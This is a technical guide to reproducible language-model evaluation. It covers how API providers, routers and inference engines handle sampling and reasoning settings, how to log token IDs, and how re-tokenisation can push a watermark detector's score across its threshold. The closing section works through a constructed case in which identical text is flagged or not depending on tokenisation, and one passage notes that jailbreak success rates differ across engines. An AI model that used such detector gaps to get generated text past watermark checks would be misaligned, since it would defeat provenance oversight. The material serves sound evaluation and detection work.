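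Routes to Claude Opus 4.7 can treat the same reasoning settings differently. The model supports only adaptive reasoning, in which the evaluator can't set a fixed number of reasoning tokens. AWS says that a request with a fixed budget fails on Bedrock with a 400 error. OpenRouter accepts the request but ignores the setting, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. LiteLLM, a library that gives many APIs a common interface, converts all five levels of reasoning effort into the same adaptive mode, as its *Day 0 Support* explains.

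How a service handles a setting can also change over time. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored the `reasoning.effort` setting for this model. Since then, it has passed the value on to Anthropic as an effort level. The same request for low effort would therefore have had the intended effect on 23 June but not on 21 June.

The choice of interface can also affect scores. Many providers offer both their own interface and one compatible with OpenAI's Chat Completions. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through Chat Completions.

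In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered very differently through a subscription client than through the API. They gave models 18 dilemmas with two options, A and B, and swapped the options in half of the trials. Through Anthropic's command-line client, Opus 4.8 mostly chose the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas, so those answers were weak evidence of its values. Through the API, the figure was 39% with reasoning off and 22% with it on. Reasoning was also off in the client, so it can't explain the drop from 61% to 39%. The client, which may add its own instructions, is a more likely explanation.

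### Testing whether a setting takes effect

API documentation does not always reliably describe how an API handles a setting. Before comparing four providers, Zhu and Zhang made 270 test calls to check the request fields and rate limits. They found four cases in which an API's behavior differed from its documentation.

| Field | Documented behaviour | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The API ignores it | The API rejected the request |
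| A type of response format | The API ignores it | The API rejected the request |
| Limit on output tokens | A hard cap | Output exceeded the cap 39-fold |
| A field in the response | Contains a value | The field was null |

A default reasoning mode overrode the output cap, allowing 39 times as many tokens as the limit specified. Another provider accepted only a temperature of 0.6, so evaluators could not use greedy decoding there.

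Published accounts also conflict on which APIs accept a seed. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) lists OpenAI among the providers whose public APIs have no seed parameter, but Zhu and Zhang sent a seed to OpenAI and had to remove it only for Mistral, whose API returned an error.

Evaluators can run similar tests. A good prompt for testing sampling settings has a one-token answer and several likely options. Suppose the most likely answer has a probability of 0.60, as "18" did. At temperature 1, the chance that 20 independent requests all return it is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If all 20 answers match, the system has probably ignored the temperature or returned a stored answer. The evaluator can then set top-p to 0.5, which should leave only "18" and make all the answers match. If they still vary, the system has probably ignored top-p.

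The same prompt can test a seed. With different seeds, the probability that two answers match is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.435$$

With the same seed, nearly all pairs should match. If only about 44% do, the seed has no effect. The evaluator won't know the true probabilities in advance but can estimate them from a first batch of answers.

Other settings need different prompts. To test the output limit, the evaluator can ask the model to list the numbers from 1 to 500 with a limit of 50 tokens, then check the token count and stop reason. To test reasoning effort, they can compare reasoning token counts at the lowest and highest levels on a few hard questions. To check whether the system prompt reaches the model, they can include an instruction to end each answer with an unusual word.

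Zhu and Zhang recommend testing each field separately for every provider and model, and recording whether the API accepts, rejects or silently ignores it.

### How much the inference engine can change a score

Pape and colleagues measured the effect of the inference engine while keeping almost everything else the same. They ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, using Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. All runs used greedy decoding, 16-bit weights, the same type of GPU and one request at a time. The researchers applied the chat template themselves and repeated each configuration with 12 seeds.

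The table gives the GSM8K results and the spreads on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Each spread is the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest scores, including the reference.

| Model | GSM8K reference | GSM8K lowest | GSM8K spread | GPQA spread | LiveCodeBench spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83% | 90.45% | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23% | 74.30% | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 |
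| Qwen3 30B | 91.74% | 91.72% | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.47% | 61.87% | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.39% | 94.01% | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 |

Ollama produced the lowest GSM8K scores for Llama and DeepSeek. DeepSeek scored 61.87% on Ollama with each of the 12 seeds, so repeating the test there would not have revealed a problem. Its answers on Ollama also differed from the reference on 27.37% of the 1,319 questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a fourth benchmark that tests factual knowledge, no model's score varied by more than 1.4 points.

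The largest differences came from two of Ollama's defaults. One was an extra start-of-text token, and removing it raised DeepSeek's GSM8K score by 7.35 points. LMDeploy added the same token for DeepSeek, and removing it there raised the score by 4.70 points. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use this token.

The other default was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This can hurt arithmetic, where a correct solution often has to repeat a number. Engines usually divide a repeated token's raw score by the penalty if the score is positive. Suppose "18" has already appeared and has a raw score of 20, while "9" hasn't appeared and has a score of 19. The penalty lowers the score of "18" to about 18.2, so greedy decoding picks "9". Setting the penalty to 1.0, which turns it off, raised DeepSeek's score by 11.67 points and Llama's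 by 1.67. The researchers tested each change separately, and DeepSeek's two gains add up to more than the whole gap between Ollama and the reference, so their effects probably overlap.

Other differences came from how the engines calculate. Prefix caching, which reuses earlier work on the start of a prompt, can change the order in which the software adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Turning it off in Ollama raised DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.54 points, or seven questions, but lowered its GSM8K score by 0.47 points. When two tokens tied for the highest score, LMDeploy picked one arbitrarily, while the reference always took the one with the lower token ID. Making LMDeploy do the same lowered DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.54 points. These numerical effects did not consistently raise or lower scores, so there is no simple correction for them.

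The gaps between engines remained in further tests on another type of GPU, with four requests at a time and at temperature 0.7. Safety results also varied. On JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers, the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek differed by 8.9 points across engines. The experiments covered fairly small models and particular engine versions, such as Ollama 0.13.5, so they do not show how large the gaps would be for a frontier model on a commercial API.

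No engine was best for every model and benchmark, and four engines or libraries each ranked first for at least one model. An evaluator who tried several and reported the best score could therefore make a model look better than it is. Pape and colleagues recommend choosing the engine before seeing any results.

### What papers report, and what they should report

Pape and colleagues also surveyed more than 35,000 papers from five machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to find the 9,018 in which researchers ran open-weight text models, and checked samples by hand. Three-quarters of these papers linked to code or a project page. Of the 6,098 that linked directly to a GitHub repository, about 63% had a file listing the required software, though such a file may omit exact versions. Among the 2,257 papers without a link, only 36% named the inference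 engine.

The researchers recommend a different record for each kind of route.

| Route | What to report |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted | Engine and version, exact model file and number format, hardware, decoding settings, template handling and optimisation settings, ideally with a container or a list of fixed software versions |
| Managed API | Provider, model identifier, date, all API parameters, and any revision or system fingerprint |
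| Router | Router and API version, routing rules, the provider and model for each request, whether retries and fallbacks were on, the exact request settings and the response metadata |

They advise repeating important evaluations run on managed APIs. For routers, they advise calling a result time-dependent if the evaluator can't fix both the provider and the model revision. They also ask for the score on each question.

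### Different scores from different providers

Provider differences became widely visible in August 2025, when the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b on the 30 problems of a 2025 American mathematics competition, running the test 32 times per provider with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025) reported the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* and updated them on 20 August.

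| Provider | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

Azure's low score came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting and ran every request at medium. Microsoft updated the software, and the score rose to match the best providers. CompactifAI sells compressed models, which probably explains its much lower score. Willison had no explanation for Amazon's score.

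Epoch AI later ran several newer open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through many providers. It ran each model and provider combination four times, retried questions that returned errors up to three times, and counted any remaining errors as wrong answers. Scores varied especially widely between providers for GLM-4.6, a new model at the time. Of the 15 providers in the chart for that model, Together and Fireworks's own API scored around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

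Many of the faults that Epoch AI found had little to do with the model's ability. Mancer, AtlasCloud and Fireworks (when reached through OpenRouter) returned empty or cut-off answers before reaching the output limit, and Mancer and Fireworks also rejected requests because of rate limits. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request set a higher one. Other requests timed out after ten minutes.

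Failed calls can bring a provider's score below 40% even if its model's answers are no worse than those from other providers. If half the calls fail and the model answers 80% of the others correctly, the score is 40%. The published averages don't show how much of each gap came from failed calls, so comparing answer quality would require separate counts of failed calls and wrong answers.

Epoch AI also found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings. This fault could produce a low score like Amazon's in August, but Epoch AI saw it only on requests that went through OpenRouter.

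Developers have since begun checking other companies' deployments of their models. OpenAI added a compatibility test to its gpt-oss code. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, released a set of checks for providers alongside Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from incorrect decoding settings. Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. The checks first test whether a provider enforces such limits and only then run benchmarks, including a long mathematics test to catch faults that short answers don't reveal. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

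Tool use needs its own test, because a mathematics benchmark could miss a fault in tool calling. In one run of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API produced 1,286 tool calls, all in the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that tool calling was broken in its first run of a Kimi K2 model on vLLM 0.11.0.

### Separating failed calls from wrong answers

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and the output limit cuts off 40 of its answers, or 8%. Of the 460 complete answers, 414 are correct. There are several ways to report this result:

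| Treatment of the 40 cut-off answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 414 / 500 | 82.8% |
| Leave them out | 414 / 460 | 90.0% |
| Rerun them with a higher limit, and 28 are correct | 442 / 500 | 88.4% |

Counting the cut-off answers as wrong makes the score 5.6 points lower than when the model has enough room to answer. Leaving them out makes the score slightly higher, because difficult questions tend to need longer answers, so the remaining questions are easier. If a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator can still give a range, from 82.8% if all 40 cut-off answers were wrong to 90.8% if all were right.

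The rerun should use the higher limit for all 500 questions if the limit could also affect complete answers, for example by changing which provider the router picks. Retrying only the cut-off questions at the old limit until their answers fit would favour short answers. Some models need a very high limit. In its migration guide for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic recommends starting with at least 64,000 output tokens at the two highest effort levels.

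To separate these cases, the script needs to give every call an outcome before the grader sees it.

| Outcome | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call | Error status, timeout, empty response or error message | Retry a fixed number of times, then report what remains |
| Cut-off answer | Stop reason for the output limit, or text that ends abruptly | Rerun with a higher limit, or report separately |
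| Filtered or refused | Stop reason for a refusal or content filter | Report separately, without retrying until the request gets through |
| Complete, but no answer found | Normal stop, but the grader extracts nothing | Check the grader, then count as wrong if the answer is missing |
| Wrong answer | Normal stop and an incorrect answer | Count as wrong |

An HTTP status of 200 means success, but Li and colleagues found providers that returned it with an empty response or one containing an error message. A script that checks only the status would send these to the grader as answers. Checking the stop reason isn't enough either, since some providers in Epoch AI's test cut answers off before the limit.

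An empty response can also come from the evaluator's own settings. Won and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned no content unless they gave it a reasoning budget. Retrying with the same settings would produce the same result, so many empty answers from one model are a reason to check the settings before blaming the provider.

Whether failed calls should lower the score depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A customer choosing a provider needs to know how often a request produces a correct answer, so Epoch AI counted failed calls as wrong answers in its provider comparison. For its public model rankings, where the aim is to compare models, it normally reruns failed calls until no errors remain. An evaluator can serve both purposes by publishing the number of calls with each outcome next to the score.

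## Why output text does not give back the original tokens

Running the saved text of an answer through the model's tokeniser can give different token IDs from those the model produced, even when both sets of IDs decode to exactly the same text. This matters if the evaluator saved only the text and someone later wants to recompute log-probabilities, check whether the answer reached the output limit, or run a detector that works on tokens.

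### One text, many token sequences

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes as having two stages. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large collection of text into bytes, then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

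A toy tokeniser for the word "boxes" can show why output text does not give back the original tokens. Its first five tokens are the letters b, o, x, e and s, with IDs 1 to 5, and four merge rules add four more.

| Rule | Merge | New token | ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b + o | bo | 6 |
| 2 | bo + x | box | 7 |
| 3 | e + s | es | 8 |
| 4 | x + es | xes | 9 |

The tokeniser starts with the five letters of "boxes". Rule 1 gives bo, x, e, s, rule 2 gives box, e, s, and rule 3 gives box, es. Rule 4 has nothing to join, because the x is already part of box. The tokeniser therefore always encodes "boxes" as [7, 8].

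Decoding doesn't use the merge rules. The software looks up each ID and joins the pieces, so different sequences can give the same text.

| The model produces | IDs | Decoded text | IDs after encoding again |
|---|---|---|---|
| box, es | [7, 8] | boxes | [7, 8] |
| box, e, s | [7, 4, 5] | boxes | [7, 8] |
| bo, xes | [6, 9] | boxes | [7, 8] |

In this vocabulary, eight token sequences decode to "boxes". The tokeniser produces [7, 8], which is the canonical tokenisation, and the other seven are non-canonical. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

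A model can produce a non-canonical sequence because it generates one token at a time without applying the merge rules. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that models give every non-canonical sequence some probability, even though their training data contains only canonical ones. For example, if the sampler draws "bo", the model can complete the word "boxes" with "xes".

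An evaluator can check whether a sequence is canonical by decoding it, encoding the text again and comparing the IDs. This round-trip test requires the original IDs. An evaluator who has only the text "boxes" will encode it as [7, 8], which passes the test whatever tokens the model produced.

Vieira and colleagues give examples from the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-2. A model can write "Thing" as Th and ing, with IDs [817, 278], but the tokeniser encodes the word as T and hing, [51, 722]. This canonical encoding is hard to guess by eye, because a tokeniser that always took the longest piece that fits would start with Th. Encoding the text again can also make the sequence longer, as when Th and inging come back as T, hing and ing.

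The same thing happens in newer models. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open-weight models from four families to replace marked words in news articles. In some of the more than 11,000 attempts, the model wrote the original word again with different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" was the single token ID 66917 in the input but [602, 8145, 179086] in the output. In a text log, the word would appear unchanged.

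### Other ways to lose the original IDs

Models also produce special tokens, such as the one that ends a turn. Decoders often leave these out of the text, so encoding the text again can't restore them. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, found that start-of-text and end-of-text tokens caused many of the lasting mismatches in Llama 2 7B's output. A model may also spell out a special token in ordinary letters and punctuation, which the tokeniser then reads as the special token. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found three such answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

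The original tokens can also be lost when the output ends partway through a character outside the basic Latin alphabet. A common Chinese character, for example, takes three bytes in UTF-8, the standard text encoding, and a model may need several tokens to produce it. If the output limit cuts the answer off between those tokens, the decoder shows a replacement symbol instead of the unfinished character, and encoding that symbol gives different token IDs.

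The round-trip test may give false alarms if it is run while an answer is still arriving, because a token can contain only part of a character. When Yan and Murawaki had Qwen2.5-7B generate Chinese text, about 88% of the tokens that failed the test when they first appeared caused no mismatch in the finished text, usually because later tokens completed the character. The test is therefore best run on the whole answer.

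Whitespace can also change. Some decoders remove the space before a full stop, and evaluation scripts often trim spaces from the start and end of an answer. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "February" with and without a leading space, so trimming an answer can change its first token ID. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenisers, also covers Unicode normalisation, which replaces a character with an equivalent form. For example, an accented letter can be stored as one character or as a letter followed by an accent.

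The evaluator may also have a different version of the tokeniser. Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* shows sample outputs from Google's online service and its local tokeniser for the same sentence and the same model name, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both split the sentence into the same eleven pieces, but all eleven IDs differ. For example, "What" is 1841 in one and 3689 in the other. Comparing token counts would not reveal this problem. Google doesn't explain why the IDs differ, but it may have used different tokeniser versions.

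### Conversations with several turns

Agents that use tools make these problems worse because they call the model many times in one task. With a typical chat API, the client resends the whole conversation at each turn as a list of messages. The server then applies the chat template and encodes everything again, including the model's earlier answers.

The server may change the text of a tool call between turns. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a model writes a call with no spaces after the colons and commas. The server converts the call into structured data, and on the next turn the template writes it back as text with a space after each one. The meaning is the same, but the text and token IDs are different.

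Sometimes the changes hide a mistake. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* warns that the software that reads tool calls may repair invalid JSON, the format the calls are written in. An evaluation that checks only the repaired call would give the model credit for a call it wrote incorrectly.

Errors can also carry over into later turns. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a case where one wrong control token made the server record a call to a tool that didn't exist. Later turns included the server's version of the call, and the server could not restore the original tokens.

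Templates may also remove text. According to LMSYS, the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop the model's reasoning from before the last user message. Some agent programs, such as Terminus-2, send the output of terminal commands as user messages, so each command can cause the template to drop reasoning that was in the model's context on the previous turn.

Dong and Qin constructed 15 cases to test these changes. Reapplying a chat template changed the earlier text in four of six conversations, and writing out a tool call again changed the text in all nine cases.

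The final conversation therefore does not reliably show what was in the prompt at each turn. Reasoning that was in the prompt on turn 3 may be missing by turn 6. To check an agent's run later, an evaluator needs the prompt token IDs from every call.

### How often the round trip fails

Yan and Murawaki gave Llama 2 7B the first ten words of English web texts and generated 1,000 continuations at each of five lengths, at temperature 1.0. Fewer than 0.3% of tokens were inconsistent, but 33.6% of the 200-token texts contained at least one inconsistent token.

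Small token rates add up over a long text. If each token has a probability *p* of causing a mismatch, and the mismatches are independent, the probability that a text of *n* tokens contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a rate of 0.2% and 200 tokens, this gives 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%. The table applies the formula to the rates that Yan and Murawaki measured.

| Tokens generated | Inconsistent tokens | Texts affected, if independent | Texts affected, measured |
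|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.176% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.204% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 0.215% | 19.4% | 17.7% |
| 200 | 0.228% | 36.7% | 33.6% |
| 400 | 0.223% | 59.1% | 53.0% |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of affected texts because mismatches tend to occur together. When a boundary moves, for example, the tokens on both sides of it change. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-7B writing Chinese, where 0.400% of tokens were inconsistent. Independent mismatches at that rate would affect 55% of 200-token texts, but the measured share was 39.4%.

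Researchers still cite the Llama 2 figures, for example in *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026), but the figures may not apply to newer models. Dong and Qin tested four models on GSM8K questions, generating 2,048 answers of up to 200 tokens for each model and prompt format.

| Model | Answers affected, plain prompt | Answers affected, with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.05% | 5.18% |
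| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24% | 0.05% |

Much of the difference from Llama 2 may come from the test itself. Dong and Qin used a top-p of 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens. They also left out answers that ended partway through a character or spelled out a special token. And arithmetic answers are more predictable than continuations of random web pages.

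Newer models may still have higher rates on open-ended text. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) measured non-canonical tokens in continuations of English, Chinese and Japanese web texts, with a different model for each language. At most 8 in 1,000 tokens were non-canonical, while Dong and Qin never found more than 0.8 in 1,000. At a rate of 8 in 1,000, about 80% of 200-token texts would contain a mismatch if mismatches were independent. The true share is probably lower, because mismatches cluster and 8 in 1,000 is an upper limit.

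These results vary too much to give a single error rate for new evaluations. Evaluators who host a model can measure the rate on their own prompts by saving the token IDs and running the round-trip test.

### Capturing the original IDs

With vLLM, the evaluator adds `"return_token_ids": true` to an ordinary chat or completion request. The response then also includes `prompt_token_ids`, which lists the input tokens after vLLM has applied the chat template, and `token_ids`, which lists the output tokens. The rest of the response keeps its usual format, so existing evaluation scripts should still work. SGLang's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet have this option when Microsoft wrote its guide.

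Much of the work on saving token IDs comes from reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards a model for good outputs. The program has to adjust the probabilities of the tokens the model actually produced. For agents, developers use a method called token-in, token-out. As LMSYS defines it, each turn's prompt must begin with the exact tokens of the previous turn's prompt and output. If a model reads 100 tokens and writes 20, the next prompt has to start with those same 120 IDs.

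LMSYS describes how its training system, Miles, does this:

1. The server encodes the first prompt and stores the IDs in a list.
2. It adds the model's output IDs to the list without decoding and encoding them again.
3. When a tool returns a result, the server applies the chat template to a short dummy conversation, once with the result and once without. It encodes the difference and adds those IDs to the list.
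4. It uses the whole list as the next prompt.

Joining two turns can require adding tokens that the model did not generate. For example, Qwen3 stops after its end-of-turn token, but its template puts a line break after that token, so Miles has to add the line break.

The third step works only if adding a tool result leaves everything before it unchanged. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) provides a twelve-line test for this, which 18 of 19 model families passed. Qwen3 failed because its template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call when the call is the last message, but omits the block once a tool result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

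Miles also checks its list by applying the template to the whole conversation from scratch. It compares the special tokens and the text between them, but ignores cases where the same text has different token IDs. Miles logs differences in the model's own messages, because models don't always follow the template's format. A difference anywhere else means Miles has a bug.

A simpler method is to repair each prompt before the model reads it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a system that keeps the output token IDs from earlier turns and puts them back into the new prompt if the conversation's text still matches. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* describes a similar repair for vLLM, but calls training on conversations with edited histories an open research problem.

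These methods can change the system an evaluator wants to test. Miles turns off the removal of old reasoning, so the prompt contains more of the model's earlier work than it would through an ordinary chat endpoint. An evaluator who wants to test the ordinary endpoint should leave its template unchanged and save the prompt and output token IDs from each call.

Forcing a model to produce only canonical token sequences changes how it samples. Janas and colleagues decode and re-encode the text after each new token, and draw another token if the number of tokens changes. This check took only 0.70 milliseconds per token with Llama 2 7B, but it misses cases like "Thing", where the canonical and non-canonical versions both have two tokens.

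### What closed APIs return instead

*Polar* (2026) notes that providers' APIs may omit token IDs, so evaluators of closed models cannot count on getting them. Google Cloud's examples for Gemini show only token counts for generated answers, and OpenAI's public API did not return IDs when Microsoft wrote its guide. Providers can add fields at any time, so it is worth checking a real response before a large run.

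Some hosts save token IDs in a separate service. For example, Fireworks AI's *Agentic RL* describes a training service that records the exact token IDs for every turn. An evaluator can't assume that the company's ordinary chat endpoint also returns them.

In an example from vLLM, the model may produce the word "HAVING" as H and AVING, while the tokeniser encodes it as HAV and ING. Encoding the output text again would then give different tokens from the ones the model produced. Closed APIs may offer partial substitutes for the original tokens.

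| Substitute | Can it reveal that the model wrote H and AVING? | What else is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | No, both versions have two tokens | Everything except the number of tokens |
| Text or bytes of each output token | Yes | Prompt tokens, and often special tokens and hidden reasoning |
| Tokenise endpoint or local tokeniser | No, it always gives HAV and ING | Special tokens and any text that the provider added |

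Token counts can catch some mismatches. If the API reports 212 output tokens and the text encodes to 210, the two sequences must differ, though the difference might only be special tokens. The sequences can also differ when the counts match. Dong and Qin found 274 places where the original and re-encoded tokens differed, and in 65 of them the number of tokens was the same.

Token counts rebuilt from text can also be slightly wrong. *MamaReason* (2026), a test of clinical language models, rebuilt the lengths of 193 failed answers from one run. Of these, 178 came to exactly 4,096 tokens, apparently because they had reached the output limit. Three came to 4,095 and three to 4,097. A script that looked for exactly 4,096 tokens could have missed those six, but a saved stop reason would have shown whether they had reached the limit.

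Some APIs return the text or bytes of each output token along with its log-probability. This is the most useful substitute because it shows where one token ends and the next begins. If the developer has published the vocabulary, the evaluator can then look up most of the token IDs. A few may remain uncertain because, as Jiang notes, two different tokens can have the same bytes.

A tokenise endpoint returns the token IDs for text that the customer supplies. This is useful for estimating the length of a prompt, but the endpoint has no record of which tokens the model generated in an earlier answer. Google's endpoint accepts only text, so it can't encode a prompt that contains an image.

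### A complete log entry

Six fields preserve the information that the text alone can't provide.

| Field | What to save | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt IDs | Every input ID, for each call | The template may add or remove text |
| Output IDs | Every output ID, including special tokens | Different sequences can decode to the same text |
| Tokeniser hash | A hash of the tokeniser's files | Files with the same name may differ |
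| Template hash | A hash of the template that the server used | One model can have several templates |
| Log-probabilities | One for each output token, and whether the engine computed them before or after applying temperature | Values recomputed from text may belong to different tokens |
| Stop reason | The value that the API returned | A rebuilt token count may not show whether the answer hit the limit |

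A tokeniser's name is not enough to identify it. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares how tokenisers handle 22 languages, used a Qwen3 tokeniser that had not finished downloading. It loaded without an error and the log listed it as active, but it returned zero tokens for every input. Comparing its hash with that of the complete file would have revealed the problem.

Evaluators should keep the text as well as the token IDs, because the IDs are meaningless without the right tokeniser. For agents, they need to record each call separately. *ProRL Agent* (2026) similarly stores input IDs, output IDs and log-probabilities with every message.

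The entry below records one call to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on an evaluator's own vLLM server. The token IDs come from Hugging Face's example, in which the question is "What's 2+2?" and the answer is "4." The other values are invented. The hashes and the list of prompt IDs are shortened, but a real entry should contain all 36 prompt IDs.

The request contained no system message, but the template added one. The 4th to 19th prompt IDs decode to "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." A log of the request alone would not have included this instruction. The last output ID, 151645, is the end-of-turn token. The output text, "4.", omits it, so encoding that text again gives only [19, 13].

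An evaluator can use the same format for a hosted API and write "not returned" wherever the provider gives no value.

```json
{
  "identity": {
    "requested_model": "Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct",
    "returned_model": "Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct",
    "route": "self-hosted",
    "endpoint": "eval-server-3, /v1/chat/completions",
    "region": "London",
    "api_version": "v1",
    "client_version": "evaluation-client 1.4.2",
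    "system_fingerprint": null,
    "request_id": "call-000001",
    "start_utc": "2026-12-01T10:15:02.114Z",
    "end_utc": "2026-12-01T10:15:02.391Z"
  },
  "serving_software": {
    "engine": "vLLM 0.11.0",
    "weights_hash": "sha256:9c2e41...",
    "number_format": "bfloat16",
    "hardware": "1 x NVIDIA H100",
    "prefix_caching": false,
    "requests_at_a_time": 1
  },
  "settings_sent": {
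    "temperature": 0,
    "top_p": 1.0,
    "top_k": 0,
    "repetition_penalty": 1.0,
    "other_penalties": "not sent",
    "seed": 7,
    "reasoning_effort": "not sent",
    "max_tokens": 256,
    "system_prompt": "not sent",
    "tools": "not sent",
    "output_schema": "not sent",
    "return_token_ids": true
  },
  "settings_applied": "as sent, confirmed in server log; template added a system prompt",
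  "retries": {
    "timeout_seconds": 60,
    "allowed": 2,
    "used": 0,
    "fallback_model": "off"
  },
  "tokenisation": {
    "tokeniser_hash": "sha256:51b7d0...",
    "template_hash": "sha256:e83a6f...",
    "prompt_token_ids": [
      151644, 8948, 198, "... 30 more IDs ...", 151644, 77091, 198
    ],
    "output_token_ids": [19, 13, 151645],
    "output_logprobs": [-0.03, -0.21, -0.01],
    "logprobs_computed": "before temperature"
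  },
  "result": {
    "question_id": "arithmetic-001",
    "question_text": "What's 2+2?",
    "output_text": "4.",
    "prompt_tokens": 36,
    "output_tokens": 3,
    "stop_reason": "stop",
    "outcome": "complete",
    "raw_request_file": "requests/000001.json",
    "raw_response_file": "responses/000001.json"
  }
}
```

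## How re-tokenising output changes what a detector reports

A detector is a program that checks a model's output for some property, such as a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated). Many detectors work on tokens. If the evaluator saved only the text, the detector has to re-tokenise it and may score different tokens from the ones the model produced.

"Detection boundary" can mean the score threshold that separates flagged from unflagged text, or the position where a flagged passage starts or ends. Re-tokenisation can move a score across the threshold, so that identical text gets the opposite result, and it can shift the start or end of a flagged passage by a few characters.

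### A token-based watermark test

In a common type of watermark, the provider's software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token is generated. It then raises the raw scores of the green tokens so they appear more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

Suppose the green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and *g* of the *T* tokens in a text are green. Without a watermark, about γ*T* tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1−γ)). The detector calculates how many standard deviations the count is above that expected number:

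$$z = \frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Li (2026) uses a test of this form in *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* and notes that detectors for token-based watermarks re-tokenise the text before scoring it.

A changed token can also alter the score of the token after it. Suppose a model writes "boxes of" as bo, xes, of, and the tokeniser re-encodes it as box, es, of. The token "of" has the same ID both times, but the software chose its green list using "xes" during generation, and the detector chooses one using "es". The token can therefore be green under one list and red under the other. Some watermarks use several earlier tokens to choose each list, so one change can affect several later scores.

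In a constructed example, γ is 0.25 and the detector flags any text with a *z* above 4. Under the normal approximation, unwatermarked text would exceed this threshold about once in 32,000 times. The model produces 200 tokens, 75 of them green. Re-encoding turns two tokens into three in two places, such as Th and inging into T, hing and ing. Each change also affects the next token's score, so eight new scores replace six old ones.

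| | Original tokens | Green | Re-encoded tokens | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 194 | 71 | 194 | 71 |
| Changed, or directly after a change | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 75 | 202 | 73 |

The two scores are:

$$z_{\text{original}} = \frac{75-50}{\sqrt{37.5}} = 4.08 \qquad z_{\text{re-encoded}} = \frac{73-50.5}{\sqrt{37.875}} = 3.66$$

The detector flags the original tokens but not the re-encoded ones, although both decode to the same text. The two extra tokens would have changed the result even without the loss of green tokens, because 75 green tokens out of 202 give a *z* of 3.98.

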